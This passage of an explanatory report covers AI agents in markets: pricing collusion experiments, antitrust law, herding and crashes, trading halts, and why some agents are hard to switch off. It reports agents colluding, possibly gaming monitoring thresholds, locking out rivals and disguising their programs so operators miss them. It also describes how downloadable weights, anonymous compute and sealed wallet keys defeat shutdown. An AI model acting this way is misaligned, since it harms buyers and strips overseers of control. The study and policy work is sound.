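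*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) tested a small DeepSeek model in a two-seller market with the same monopoly price, about 1.92, and found that a similar instruction made things worse. The average price rose from 1.67 to 1.90, while the collusion index fell from 0.44 to 0.19. Buyers paid more and sellers earned less. Adding Wikipedia's definition of a cartel raised the price further, to 2.07. Telling the agents only that they should maximise profit and that someone would monitor them worked slightly better, with a price of 1.62 and an index of 0.28.

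In the quantity market of *Institutional AI*, a written ban on collusion and market division reduced severe collusion only from 50% to 44% of runs, a difference that could easily be chance. With the ban, the average severity of collusion between pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents rose from 2.9 to 3.6 on a scale from 0 to 4, although the same model had responded strongly to Keppo and colleagues' instruction. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) found that a warning lowered the prices of DeepSeek-V3.1 agents, but some prices stayed above the competitive level.

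These results may be mixed partly because the agents don't know the demand for their product, so they can't work out the competitive price. Even an agent that tries to follow its instructions has to guess that price, and GPT-5-mini may have guessed too low and the small DeepSeek model too high.

An instruction not to collude also gives a firm an easy alibi. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* notes that a firm's prompt is the most obvious place to look for its intentions. A firm could add a ban on collusion that it knows doesn't work and show it to the authorities later. Keppo and colleagues doubt that anyone could check which instructions firms really use.

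### Making collusion unprofitable

Penalties could work even if the agent doesn't care about the rule. To deter collusion, a penalty times the chance of paying it must be at least as large as the extra profit from colluding. Suppose the two sellers from earlier may have to pay their buyers three times the overcharge, as in successful private antitrust suits in the US. At a price of 11, the overcharge is 3 on each of nine units, so each seller would owe 81 for an extra profit of 9, and collusion becomes unprofitable once the chance of having to pay is above one in nine. At 9.5, each would owe 47.25 for an extra profit of 6.75, so the chance has to be above one in seven, which makes modest collusion harder to deter.

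A fixed fine is the same whether the overcharge is small or large, so sellers who collude despite it may as well charge the full cartel price. Garra cites a 2005 model by the economist Joseph Harrington in which fixed fines don't change a cartel's long-run price, but higher damages or a higher chance of detection lower it.

Garra then gave agents the instructions that had led to higher prices in Fish and colleagues' experiment, and deducted expected damages from their profits. Their prices came close to the competitive level. However, there was less collusion to remove than in the original experiment, because prices in about a quarter of the runs were no higher than that level even without damages. Adding a third seller that priced at random had an even stronger effect, though it's unclear who would run such a business.

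*Institutional AI* combined monitoring with a public set of rules called a governance graph. The graph lists every status a firm can have and every permitted move between them, so the enforcer can't improvise. A firm that shows signs of market division first gets a warning, then fines of 35% to 100% of its profit for the round, and finally a five-round suspension. It can earn credits towards smaller fines by returning to normal behaviour. Each agent sees its current status every round, and software records every decision in a log that nobody can rewrite.

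Severe collusion fell to 5.6% of runs under these rules, and average severity fell in all six pairings of models. But the threat of penalties was rarely enough to deter agents by itself. They received at least one warning or sanction in 81 of the 90 runs, and the system imposed 427 fines in total.

The severity rating also uses the same two quantities that the monitoring program penalised, firms' specialisation and their dominance of a good. Agents could therefore have learned to lower their severity ratings without charging buyers less. Total profits fell by 16%, but the fines probably account for part of that. *Institutional AI* acknowledges that agents might learn to game fixed thresholds.

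Fines don't always work. In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, a "warden" agent fined the small DeepSeek model, and the collusion index fell only from 0.44 to 0.39. Directly steering the model's reasoning lowered the index to 0.01, but only someone who controls the model can do that.

Deshpande and Jacobson suggest regulating only the largest firms. In their five-firm quantity market, they replaced the GPT-4 agent of the largest firm, which had 35% of the market, with a program that always chooses the most profitable output given what the other firms produced in the last period. Prices moved towards the competitive level, and nearly reached it when the second-largest firm, with 25% of the market, also used such a program. The unregulated agents adapted too. This evidence comes from only three runs of each version.

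This remedy may work less well where firms set prices. When firms set quantities, a firm that knows its rival will always make the most profitable reply can expand its output and make the rival cut back, which usually lowers the price. When firms set prices, it gains by charging more. Buyers then pay slightly more than the competitive price, though far less than a cartel's, as with the price leader in the two-seller example. Such a program also needs accurate cost and demand figures, which the regulator would have to check. Deshpande and Jacobson expect practical and legal difficulties with enforcement.

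An online marketplace can reward price cuts without knowing sellers' costs, because it decides which sellers customers see first. Keppo and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest, who showed that platforms can destabilise collusion by steering customers to cheaper sellers. Suppose two sellers both charge 11, and the platform sends half of the more expensive seller's customers to the cheaper one. A seller that cuts its price by one cent then sells about 13.5 units instead of 9 and earns about 40 more in that period, roughly four times the gain from the best price cut without steering. If both sellers earn 72 per period afterwards, the high price holds only if w, the weight they give to next period's profit, is at least 0.82, compared with 0.53 without steering.

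However, steering also makes the price war that follows a price cut more painful, and harsher punishment helps hold a cartel together. Sellers could also take turns being the cheapest. In simulations with Q-learning programs, Johnson and colleagues found that a platform may need more elaborate rules that also consider sellers' past behaviour. Not every platform will want low prices, since many earn a commission on each sale. *Institutional AI* cites work by Affonso on "vertical tacit collusion", in which platforms and sellers separately learn strategies that together exploit the biases of AI shopping agents.

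### When silent collusion is lawful

A court can impose penalties only if the law forbids what the agents did. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade, and courts take this to require an agreement. Two sellers that watch each other and separately decide to keep their prices high haven't agreed on anything. In *Brooke Group* (1993), the Supreme Court described this behavior, known as tacit collusion, as "not in itself unlawful". One reason is that it's hard to say what a court should order the sellers to do instead, since a seller can hardly ignore its competitors' prices when setting its own.

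Plaintiffs therefore need further evidence, such as secret meetings or price rises that would make no sense for a firm acting alone. Even a written confession may not be enough. In the *Text Messaging* case, a T-Mobile executive had called a price rise "colusive" in an email to a colleague. The phone companies still won in 2015, because the evidence fitted tacit collusion at least as well as an agreement. An agent's reasoning log could be inconclusive for the same reason. If the agent writes that it is keeping its price high to avoid a price war, the log is good evidence of why it did so, but the conduct is probably legal.

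EU law also covers "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly cooperate instead of facing the risks of competition, even if they never reach an agreement. But a concerted practice requires direct or indirect contact between the firms, and firms remain free to adapt intelligently to what their competitors do.

Courts can infer collusion from slight contact. In *Eturas* (2016), a Lithuanian travel-booking platform sent agencies a system message saying that it would cap online discounts at 3%. The EU's Court of Justice held that courts could presume that agencies which knew of the message had colluded, unless they distanced themselves from it. UK law also covers both agreements and concerted practices. The UK's competition authority issued a warning on AI agents in March 2026, but this didn't extend the law to sellers that merely watch each other.

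Firms whose agents agreed on price floors by message would therefore face liability under both US and EU law if courts treat the agents' messages as the firms' own. Even an offer that nobody accepts can be risky in the US, where the Federal Trade Commission has treated invitations to collude as an unfair method of competition. The GPT-4 agents that kept prices high without communicating probably broke neither US nor EU law, although buyers would have paid the same as if the agents had explicitly agreed on those prices.

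### Rent-setting software and new rules

Cases are easiest when people make a deal and software carries it out. In 2015, David Topkins, who sold posters on Amazon, agreed to plead guilty in the US to fixing prices with competitors through coordinated pricing software. Cases are harder when rivals never speak to each other but all use the same software supplier.

The best-known example is RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents to landlords. In August 2024, the US Justice Department and eight states sued the company. They alleged that competing landlords gave it private data about their leases, and that its software used the data to recommend and align rents.

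RealPage agreed to a settlement in November 2025, without a fine or an admission of wrongdoing. Its software may no longer use competitors' private data when it recommends a rent. RealPage may train its models on such data only if it is at least 12 months old, and the models may not estimate local effects for any area smaller than a state. The company must also remove or redesign features that limited rent cuts or aligned competitors' prices, accept a court-appointed monitor, and help the government in its case against landlords. The Justice Department published the proposed judgment in the Federal Register in 2026. Such a settlement becomes a final judgment only when a judge approves it.

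Keppo and colleagues see their experiment as support for this remedy, because DeepSeek agents charged less when one of them couldn't see the other's past prices. But the settlement restricts private data, and in many markets rivals' prices are public. The settlement doesn't stop landlords from each using an agent that reads every competing listing.

Restricting data can also backfire. Rental records reveal both what competitors charge and what tenants are willing to pay. A 2024 study by Bimpikis and colleagues, cited by Keppo and colleagues, found that limiting competing firms' access to consumer data can leave those consumers worse off.

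Using the same software as a competitor isn't enough to break the law. In August 2025, a federal appeals court rejected a claim against Las Vegas hotels that had each licensed the same pricing software. The guests who sued didn't claim that the software passed one hotel's confidential data to another, and the court saw no restraint of trade in the separate licences.

Some states have since changed their rules. A California law, in force since January 2026, covers any "common pricing algorithm", meaning a method used by two or more parties that draws on competitors' data to influence prices. The law prohibits using or distributing such an algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or coercing somebody into adopting the prices it recommends. It also makes cases easier to start, because plaintiffs no longer have to present facts that tend to exclude independent action. The definition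 isn't limited to private data, so it might cover two shops that use the same AI pricing agent. But the law still requires an agreement or coercion, which silent collusion between separate agents doesn't involve.

New York went further, but only for housing. Its law, in force since December 2025, treats landlords as having made an illegal agreement if they knowingly or recklessly set rents using software that coordinates between them, even if they never spoke to each other. RealPage challenged the law in court before it took effect. Lawmakers could extend this approach to other markets, though they would have to define "coordinates" carefully to avoid banning ordinary price comparison.

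### Who answers for the agent?

The European Commission considers a firm responsible for its pricing software. Its 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors compare an algorithm to an employee or an outside consultant working under the firm's direction or control. The firm chooses the agent, writes its instructions and keeps the profit. If it could avoid liability by not knowing what the agent was doing, it would have a good reason not to find out. Keppo and colleagues quote a senior US Justice Department official who warned of "fully automated cartels operating without any human involvement". If firms were not liable in such a case, there would be nobody to pay the buyers back.

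The opposing view is that this may punish firms that couldn't have foreseen the outcome. In Fish and colleagues' experiment, a few harmless-looking lines in the instructions led to much higher prices, and in Lee's markets the outcome depended on the rivals' models too. A careful firm could test its agent alone, find nothing wrong and still end up in a market with cartel prices. If it were liable anyway, it might stop using agents, including those that would have made the market more competitive.

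EU law already considers foresight when deciding whether a firm is liable for an outside contractor's collusion. In *VM Remonts* (2016), the Court of Justice held that a firm is liable if it directed or controlled the contractor, if it knew of the plan and meant to contribute, or if it could reasonably have foreseen the collusion and accepted the risk. A firm is liable for an employee's collusion even if its managers knew nothing about it, so a court that compared an AI agent to an employee would be stricter than one that compared it to a contractor. An agent that a software company runs for many shops is more like a contractor than one that a shop configures and supervises itself.

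The objection that a firm could not have foreseen collusion is weakest when agents can message each other. In several published experiments, agents used a private channel to fix prices, so a firm that gives its agent such a channel to competitors can hardly claim to be surprised. The objection is stronger for a firm whose agent only reads posted prices, but such a firm is rarely liable under current law anyway.

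Making firms liable for silent collusion too would require a law that applies even without an agreement. In 2018, Harrington proposed banning pricing programs with certain properties. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* argues for certifying agents before they make market decisions. Firms would then know in advance what they may use, which would answer much of the objection about foresight. But certifying the model alone would be of little use, because prices also depend on the instructions, the harness and the rivals. Certifiers would have to test the whole agent against a range of competitors, and retest it whenever the firm changed its instructions.

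## Can agents wreck a market without colluding, and do trading halts stop them?

Agents can wreck a market without coordinating, and rules against collusion don't prevent this. In finance, the usual cause is herding, where many traders buy or sell at the same time for the same reason. AI agents may be especially prone to herding because thousands of them can run on the same few models and read the same news within seconds.

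### How each reaction becomes the next signal

Simple software can already make a fall in prices larger. Some funds promise twice the daily return of a share index. For every 100 that investors put in, such a fund might borrow another 100 and hold 200 in shares. If the index drops 5%, the shares are worth 190 and the investors' stake is 90 after subtracting the loan, so the fund has to sell 10 in shares to get back to twice the stake. Other funds of this kind sell on the same day, which pushes the index down further. The Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026) cites recent swings in South Korean shares as evidence that such funds can deepen a fall.

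How far the price drops depends on how much selling each fall provokes. Suppose bad news lowers a price by 1%, and every fall leads to more selling, which lowers the price again by a fraction k of that fall. The total is then

total fall = 1% ÷ (1 − k).

The price drops 2% when k is 0.5, 5% when k is 0.8, and 10% when k is 0.9. If k reaches 1, the price keeps falling until the sellers run out of shares or new buyers arrive. Disagreement among traders keeps k low, because some buy what others are selling.

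Similar agents would disagree less, but would also share mistakes. Suppose 100 traders each misjudge a share's value by about 10%. If their errors are unrelated, most of them cancel out, and the average judgement is off by about 1%. If any two traders' errors have a correlation of 0.5, halfway between unrelated and identical, the average is off by about 7%, and adding a million more traders of the same kind barely reduces that error.

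Some evidence suggests that models' judgements are correlated in this way. Klement's *The downside of AI for investment analysis* describes a test in which the MIT economist Andrew Lo and colleagues asked seven language models to value a stock in 64 scenarios with different prices, analyst opinions and volatility. The more capable a model was, the more its valuations moved together across the scenarios. The test measured how alike each model's own answers were, not how closely different models agreed, but Klement expects different models to agree too, since they learn from much the same data.

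The Straits Times' *Wall Street’s AI race is fuelling new fears of crowded trading* reports on a study of nearly a million holdings of institutional funds by Meng and Chen of New York University. They found that portfolios had become more alike as AI spread through the industry, especially at firms that used it more. This doesn't prove that AI was the cause, because funds can also grow alike for other reasons, such as a few technology companies coming to dominate the market.

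A shared signal can also be false. In another study that the newspaper describes, Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov built ten trading systems on language models and altered financial headlines in ways a person would hardly notice, such as swapping letters for near-identical characters. The altered headlines fooled all ten systems. In the worst case, tampering with news about one stock on one day cut a system's total return over 14 months by about 18 percentage points. They measured losses to individual portfolios, not to a whole market, but if many traders used the same model, one altered headline could make them all sell.

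In theory, the danger could grow faster than the use of AI. *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (2026) models a market where AI traders share part of their information and their predictions affect what they predict. As these traders' share of trading rises, the feedback between them and the market grows more than proportionally, because market makers, the firms that quote prices to buyers and sellers, change their pricing in response. Without that change, the feedback grows only in proportion. The paper also suggests a way to recognise this herding in real data. Traders who share a signal should make similar errors even on calm days, whereas panicking traders would become alike only in a crisis.

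### A flooded queue and a turf war

In the job-queue run described near the start, the system accepted only about one in 20,500 of the requests that Anthropic's agents sent. This could happen without any agent having a hostile aim. If capacity is scarce and everyone else keeps asking, an agent that asks less often probably loses its turn. But every extra request crowds the queue, which gives the others a reason to ask more often.

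Anthropic calls its agents "low variance", meaning that copies with the same model, tools and context tend to choose the same action, even a bad one. When it told each agent in a swarm to create something impressive, more than half built either a compiler that can compile itself or a ray tracer, a program that simulates light. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could talk to each other. Anthropic expects agents in the outside world to vary more, because they will have different histories and won't all run on Claude.

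The early internet had a similar problem to the queue. In October 1986, computers that got no reply kept resending their data, and the speed of one link in California fell from 32,000 bits per second to 40. Engineers fixed this without halting traffic by changing the software so that each computer slowed down when it noticed congestion, as Jacobson described in *Congestion Avoidance and Control* (1988). The operator of a job queue could similarly limit each agent to one request a minute. Slowing agents down is harder in a financial market, where a trader who waits may get a worse price.

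The sabotage experiment, in which three agents tried to rewrite the same program in different languages, is a case of conflict rather than herding. The three agents in each run used the same model, and Anthropic tested each model in 120 four-hour runs. It counted a run as settled by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all three agreed on a way to end the dispute.

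With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended by force or never settled, and dozens were still unresolved after four hours. Runs with Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models mostly settled within two hours. Mythos 5's 98% truce rate overstates how peaceful its runs were, because in some of them one agent locked the others out before eventually letting them back in. A market could suffer a lot of damage before the agents settled.

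Some agents also tried to hide their programs from each other. Opus 4.6 planned to make its Rust program identify itself as TypeScript, so that a rival's script would mistake it for the rival's own program and leave it running. Opus 4.8 used a script to kill competing programs and gave it a harmless-looking name that changed each time. A human operator who tried to stop these programs by name could have missed them too.

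### Trading programs that hold back

Trading programs can also make a market fragile by colluding. Suppose two speculators privately know that a share priced at 100 is worth 110, and each block of shares they buy raises the price by 1. If they compete, each buys 3.33 blocks, the price rises to 106.7, and each earns 11.1. If they collude, each buys only 2.5 blocks, the price stops at 105, and each earns 12.5. Other investors then see a price that has moved only half of the way to the true value, instead of two thirds.

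Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, found that programs can learn to hold back like this "without agreement, communication, or intent". They first worked out when informed speculators could collude in a theoretical market, then replaced the speculators with programs that learn by trial and error, much like the Q-learning programs that kept prices high in the pricing experiments.

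The programs held back for different reasons depending on how much random trading there was. When there was fairly little, an unexpectedly large price movement suggested that somebody had traded too aggressively, and the programs learned to respond by trading aggressively themselves. When there was a lot, they couldn't tell a rival's order from random trading, but they still traded cautiously because of a flaw in how they learned. Large orders lose the most when the price happens to move the wrong way. After a few such losses, a program may rate large orders as bad and stop trying them, even if they would be profitable on average.

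Goldstein (2026) calls the first mechanism "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity". In both cases, prices reflect less information and the market becomes less liquid, so trades move prices more. Holding back doesn't crash a market by itself, but the lower liquidity makes a sudden wave of selling more damaging.

The same three researchers then gave the programs an explicit ability to plan ahead in *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*. The paper also adds trend-following investors, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall, and arbitrageurs, who trade against mispriced shares but have limited means to do so. The researchers presented the work in 2025, and Knowledge at Wharton covered it for a wider audience in *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026).

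Suppose the speculators buy a share at around 100 and push it to 105. Trend-followers respond to the rise by buying, which drives the price to 115. The speculators sell to them on the way up and on the way down, and the price drops back to 100, leaving the trend-followers with the loss. The scheme also works in reverse, with speculators driving a price too low and buying back cheaply.

In *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, the programs discovered such strategies without communicating, but they settled on the destabilising ones when trend-following was strong. If no large bubble forms, speculators have little means of punishing one that abandons the strategy. The result therefore depends on how many trend-followers a real market has and whether they keep buying after several losses. A trading halt might not help trend-followers much if it starts only when the price is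 already falling fast, because the speculators may have sold most of their shares by then and the trend-followers can't sell during the halt.

### A run on a fund

Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) simulated something closer to a bank run in *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*. The European Central Bank published the work, though the views are the researchers' own. Each AI investor held shares in a fund and had to decide whether to keep them or redeem them for a small but certain payment.

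If the fund's investments are bad enough, it fails whatever the investors do. If they are good enough, it survives even if everyone redeems. In between, it makes sense for each investor to do what the others do, so the outcome depends on what investors expect of each other.

All the Q-learning investors redeemed, even when the fund was strong enough to survive a full run. An investor that stays sometimes gets nothing because the fund defaults, and each such loss lowers the program's estimate of what staying is worth. Once the program always redeems, it gets no new results to correct that estimate, even though staying would usually have paid more. Anand and colleagues call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid won't sit on a cold one either. A similar flaw made Dou and colleagues' programs avoid large orders, which raised their profits,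 whereas redeeming left all the investors worse off.

The language-model investors never redeemed when the fund was strong. When its strength was in the middle range, some redeemed and others did not. Although the investors were identical and had the same instructions, some predicted that the others would stay and some predicted that they would leave.

This complicates the claim that similar models act alike. The job queue had an obvious choice, and every agent made it. In the fund, theory supports two choices equally well, and the instructions gave the agents no reason to prefer either. When Anand and colleagues gave each language-model investor its own slightly inaccurate information about the fund, the investors' beliefs became more alike and they took the same action. So giving agents different information doesn't necessarily make them behave differently.

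Which of these results matters most depends on what traders use. Anand and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithmic trading based on machine learning makes up 60% to 70% of share trading by volume in the US and other large markets. Yet only 5% of asset managers in a 2026 survey gave AI even partly autonomous authority over trades or investment recommendations, according to The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks*. The programs that learn by trial and error are therefore probably more relevant for now, although commercial trading software is far more elaborate than simple Q-learning.

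Consumers' agents could also start bank runs. Suppose millions of people tell their agents to keep their savings wherever they are safest and earn the most. A rumour about one bank could then lead the agents to empty it within minutes, each following its owner's instructions. EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026) reports that Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, warned on 16 November 2026 that agents could move deposits faster than banks can respond.

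### Five seconds in Chicago

The best-known successful trading halt happened on 6 May 2010, when US share prices collapsed and mostly recovered within about half an hour. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission reconstructed the event in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

At 2:32 p.m., in an already nervous market, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, at any price. High-frequency traders, whose software buys and sells within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and soon began trading them with one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. This trading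 raised the volume, so the program sold faster.

At 2:45:28, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software paused trading in the contract for five seconds because the waiting orders would have moved the price too far at once. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to rise. The pause had given buyers time to come back. The exchange hadn't found or stopped the fund's program, which had been adding to the fall and kept selling for several more minutes as the price recovered.

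The futures price had fallen more than 5% in under five minutes and turned around almost immediately after the pause, which suggests that the pause helped. But the recovery might have started without it, and there is no way to rerun the afternoon to find out. Economists also still disagree about how much the fund's program contributed to the fall.

The disruption was worse in the shares themselves, which traded on many venues with no common pause for individual stocks. Some shares traded at a cent and others at $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those of moments before. There was a market-wide halt for shares, but the Dow Jones index had to fall 10% to trigger it, and the fall stopped just short of that.

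### The American thresholds and the Chinese ones

US exchanges have since lowered the threshold. Under rules in force since 2013, all US share trading pauses for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. Neither pause applies in the last 35 minutes of the day. A fall of 20% at any time ends trading for the day. Trading in an individual share also pauses for five minutes if its price stays at the edge of a set band.

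The 7% halt took effect four times in March 2020, as investors reacted to the spread of Covid-19. Each time, trading resumed after 15 minutes, and the fall never reached 13%. Halting trading could give people time to think, but the bad news was true, and the halts didn't reverse the losses. On 16 March, the index still closed 12% down.

China fared much worse with its market-wide breaker, which took effect at the start of 2016. A move of 5% in the CSI 300 share index paused trading for 15 minutes, and a move of 7% closed the market for the day. On 4 January, the first trading day, the index hit both limits. On 7 January it hit the first within 13 minutes of opening and the second almost as soon as trading resumed. The authorities suspended the breaker that evening, after four trading days.

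The rule gave investors a reason to sell as the index approached the limit, because the market might close before they could sell later. Their selling pushed the index closer still, which economists call the magnet effect. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) shows in a theoretical model that prices become much more volatile near the threshold. The Chinese limits were also only two percentage points apart, so the index was already close to shutting the market after the first pause. The first two American limits were six points apart. An industry group that studied the American halts of March 2020 found no significant magnet effect.

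Restricting withdrawals from a fund can create the same problem. Under rules the SEC adopted in 2014, a US money market fund could block redemptions once its easily sold assets fell below 30% of the total. In March 2020, investors left faster as funds approached that limit. The SEC abolished these blocks in 2023. A similar rule for the fund in Anand and colleagues' simulation could therefore bring the run forward, at least if the investors could anticipate it.

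AI agents might make the magnet effect stronger. A language model has probably been trained on the exchange's rules and a good deal about China's breaker, and it can track the distance to a threshold all day. Exchanges could keep the trigger secret or vary it at random, but then honest traders couldn't plan around it, and agents might still learn it from experience. Exchanges could also set the thresholds further apart, as the US does.

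### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

A market-wide halt is of little use when one firm's software goes wrong. In late July 2012, the US trading firm Knight Capital installed new software on seven of its eight order-routing servers. The eighth still contained a function that the firm no longer used, and when the firm began trading with the new software on 1 August, a reused setting switched that function on. The function kept sending orders without registering that the customers' orders had already been filled. In 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, and Knight lost more than $460 million.

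Market-wide halts didn't apply because the S&P 500 barely moved. Knight could have disconnected its servers, but its staff didn't know which part of the system was at fault. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old function there too. According to the SEC's 2013 order against Knight, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails about an error in the function before the market opened, but nobody acted on them.

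EU rules in force since 2018 require firms that trade by algorithm to have a kill function that can immediately cancel all their unexecuted orders. A kill function would have helped Knight, but only once somebody decided to use it, and it can't undo completed trades. Knight ended up with unwanted positions worth billions of dollars and had to sell them at a loss.

Switching off an AI agent could take longer than stopping Knight's software. Knight's staff were looking for a fault in fixed code on machines they owned, whereas an agent's decision may come from its instructions, its memory, its model or a message from another agent. The firm also has to decide what to do about the agent's unfinished trades. If an agent has bought shares and is stopped before it sells futures to offset the risk, its owner is left exposed.

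### What a halt needs

The Chicago pause worked under favourable conditions, because all trading in the contract went through one exchange, which could stop every order at once. When an asset trades in several places, a halt in one can send sellers to the others or leave traders unable to value related assets. On 24 August 2015, US exchanges paused individual stocks and funds 1,278 times. Many of the halts affected funds that hold baskets of shares, and traders struggled to value these funds while some of their shares weren't trading. An asset that trades on a blockchain may have no operator who can pause trading.

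The operator also needs a trigger it can measure. A 7% fall in prices is easy to see, and so is a flood of requests in a job queue. Bank deposits have no public price, so the first sign of a run may be the money leaving. Collusive prices are stable, so they give no signal.

A five-second pause is too short for a person to understand what is happening, so the one in Chicago mostly gave trading firms' software and staff a chance to send new orders. A 15-minute halt helps only if somebody decides during it that prices have fallen too far and is ready to buy. If most traders are similar AI agents, they may read the same news during the halt and still want to sell when the market reopens, in which case the halt would delay the fall without making it smaller. Halts would work better if some people or differently built agents had money set aside to buy.

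For the same reason, switching off only the AI agents could make a crash worse, since some of them would be buyers. In May 2010, prices fell so far partly because many firms that normally stand ready to buy had switched off their own systems. Exchanges might be able to single out AI agents, because EU rules already make traders mark orders from algorithms, and regulators could require a similar mark for agents. But pausing everybody for a short time doesn't require anyone to tell an agent's order from a person's, and it doesn't leave sellers trading without those buyers.

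### What the Bank of England has proposed

In January 2026, a committee of British MPs accused the Bank of England and the UK's financial conduct regulator of a "wait-and-see approach" to AI that exposed the public to "potential serious harm", according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*. The Bank rejected this in April. In a letter to the committee, it said it was running simulations and scenario analyses focused on herding, Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports.

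Breeden said in her June speech that the Bank is working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, to find out which features of an agent's design lead to herding. The market-wide guardrails she mentioned are only a possibility to explore, in case faulty models cause a "market meltdown". She also doubted that a person could realistically approve everything agents do.

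Breeden also raised the possibility of building public policy goals into agents' objectives. For example, a firm could instruct its agent to sell more slowly when the whole market is falling. But the firm would lose money whenever other agents sold first, so it would have the same reason to delete this instruction as to delete a ban on collusion. The instruction could work only if a regulator imposed it on every firm and could check that they complied.

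The Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, went further in September and called for an AI kill switch ahead of regulation (Popowicz, 2026, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*). The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee didn't propose one when it discussed AI agents in November. It judged that important financial functions still made limited use of agents, and that the adequacy of system-wide safeguards "would need to be assessed" as agents became faster and more autonomous.

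The committee was more definite about what those safeguards would depend on. It wants authorities and firms to be able to trace which agent acted, for whom and with what permissions, because failures are otherwise harder to contain. It also wants quick answers on who is liable when an agent causes a loss. It recognised that these measures have limits, since agents can destabilise a market together even when each does what its owner intends. Tracing would have helped Knight's staff find their fault, but there would be no faulty agent to find in a bank run where a million agents had followed their instructions.

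### Keeping agents' markets apart

Another approach is to limit the damage in advance. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, describes markets of AI agents as "sandbox economies" and classifies them by whether somebody designed them and how easily money and shocks pass between them and the human economy. The researchers think the world is drifting towards a very large agent economy that nobody designed and that is wide open to the human one. They argue that people should design such markets deliberately and choose how open to make them.

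In a completely closed market, agents might bid for computing time with credits that nobody can exchange for money. If the price of credits collapsed, some jobs would wait longer, but nobody would lose their savings. The job-queue experiment was roughly closed in this way, and its failure harmed nobody outside it.

However, agents are useful mostly because they are connected to the human economy. A shopping agent is of little use if it can't pay a shop. The agents in Anthropic's classifieds market were useful because they sold real snowboards for real money, which they couldn't have done in a closed market.

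A partly open market could limit how much money moves between it and the outside economy. If agents trade in credits, and an operator exchanges at most $1 million worth of them for dollars each hour, a crash in that market could drain no more than $1 million an hour from whoever backs the credits. But the limit would also give agents a reason to rush to get out at the first sign of trouble, as Chinese investors did in 2016, and they might flood the operator with requests. People who counted their credits as savings would lose money in a crash even if no money left the market.

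The Bank of England's committee noted that some banks have already restricted other companies' agents from accessing their customers' accounts. This limits how quickly agents could withdraw a bank's deposits, but it may also protect the bank from competition, because agents without access can't move customers' money to better accounts. The restriction works only when agents have to go through the bank to reach the money, so it doesn't stop an agent that holds its own funds on a blockchain.

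## Why are some agents hard to switch off?

An agent that holds its own funds on a blockchain still has to run on a machine, call a model and reach the sites where it trades. To stop it, somebody has to remove one thing it needs and every substitute for that thing. This is easy with most agents, because they rent nearly everything from companies that know their customers and can close their accounts.

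### What an agent needs to keep running

| What the agent needs | Usual arrangement | Arrangement that is harder to cut off |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Its developer runs it and sells access | Anyone can download it and run a copy |
| Harness | Works with one supplier's model | Calls another model if one supplier refuses |
| Computing power | A cloud company rents it to a named customer | Hosts rent it to anyone who pays in cryptocurrency |
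| Money | A bank account or card in the principal's name | A blockchain wallet that needs no bank |
| Keys that authorise payments | The principal or a payment company holds them | Sealed hardware hides them from everybody |
| Network access and accounts | Logins that belong to an identifiable person | Services that ask for no login |

Once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, nobody can recall the copies. A harness that loses access to a hosted model can switch to one of these copies. Because models set prices so differently, a pricing agent that changes models this way could collude more or trade less well.

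Buyers can also purchase computing power anonymously. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (Hu and Long, 2026) describes networks that sell it, even to a program, "without an account, a company, or a jurisdiction consenting". Some services already sell answers from downloadable models this way for cryptocurrency, so an agent can pay for the model responses it relies on.

A bank requires identity documents to open an account, and an agent has none. *The Agent Economy* (2026) points out that a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep in agreement, requires only a key pair. The pair consists of a public number that works like an account number and a linked secret number that signs payments. Software can generate both in a fraction of a second without anyone's permission. Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, therefore expects agents to start dealing with one another mostly in decentralised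 finance, where people already lend and trade through programs on a blockchain, and only later at regulated firms.

Whoever knows the secret key to an agent's wallet controls its money, so an owner who keeps a copy can empty the wallet as a crude off switch. The owner can lose that option if the agent runs in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner can't read or alter. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) explains that an agent can generate its key inside one, so that not even the person who deployed the agent can extract the key or sign in its place.

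The same hardware can also restrain an agent. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) describes services like Turnkey, which keep keys in sealed hardware and sign a payment only if it passes preset checks, such as a size limit. The hardware enforces whatever rules someone puts in it, including a rule that nobody may interfere.

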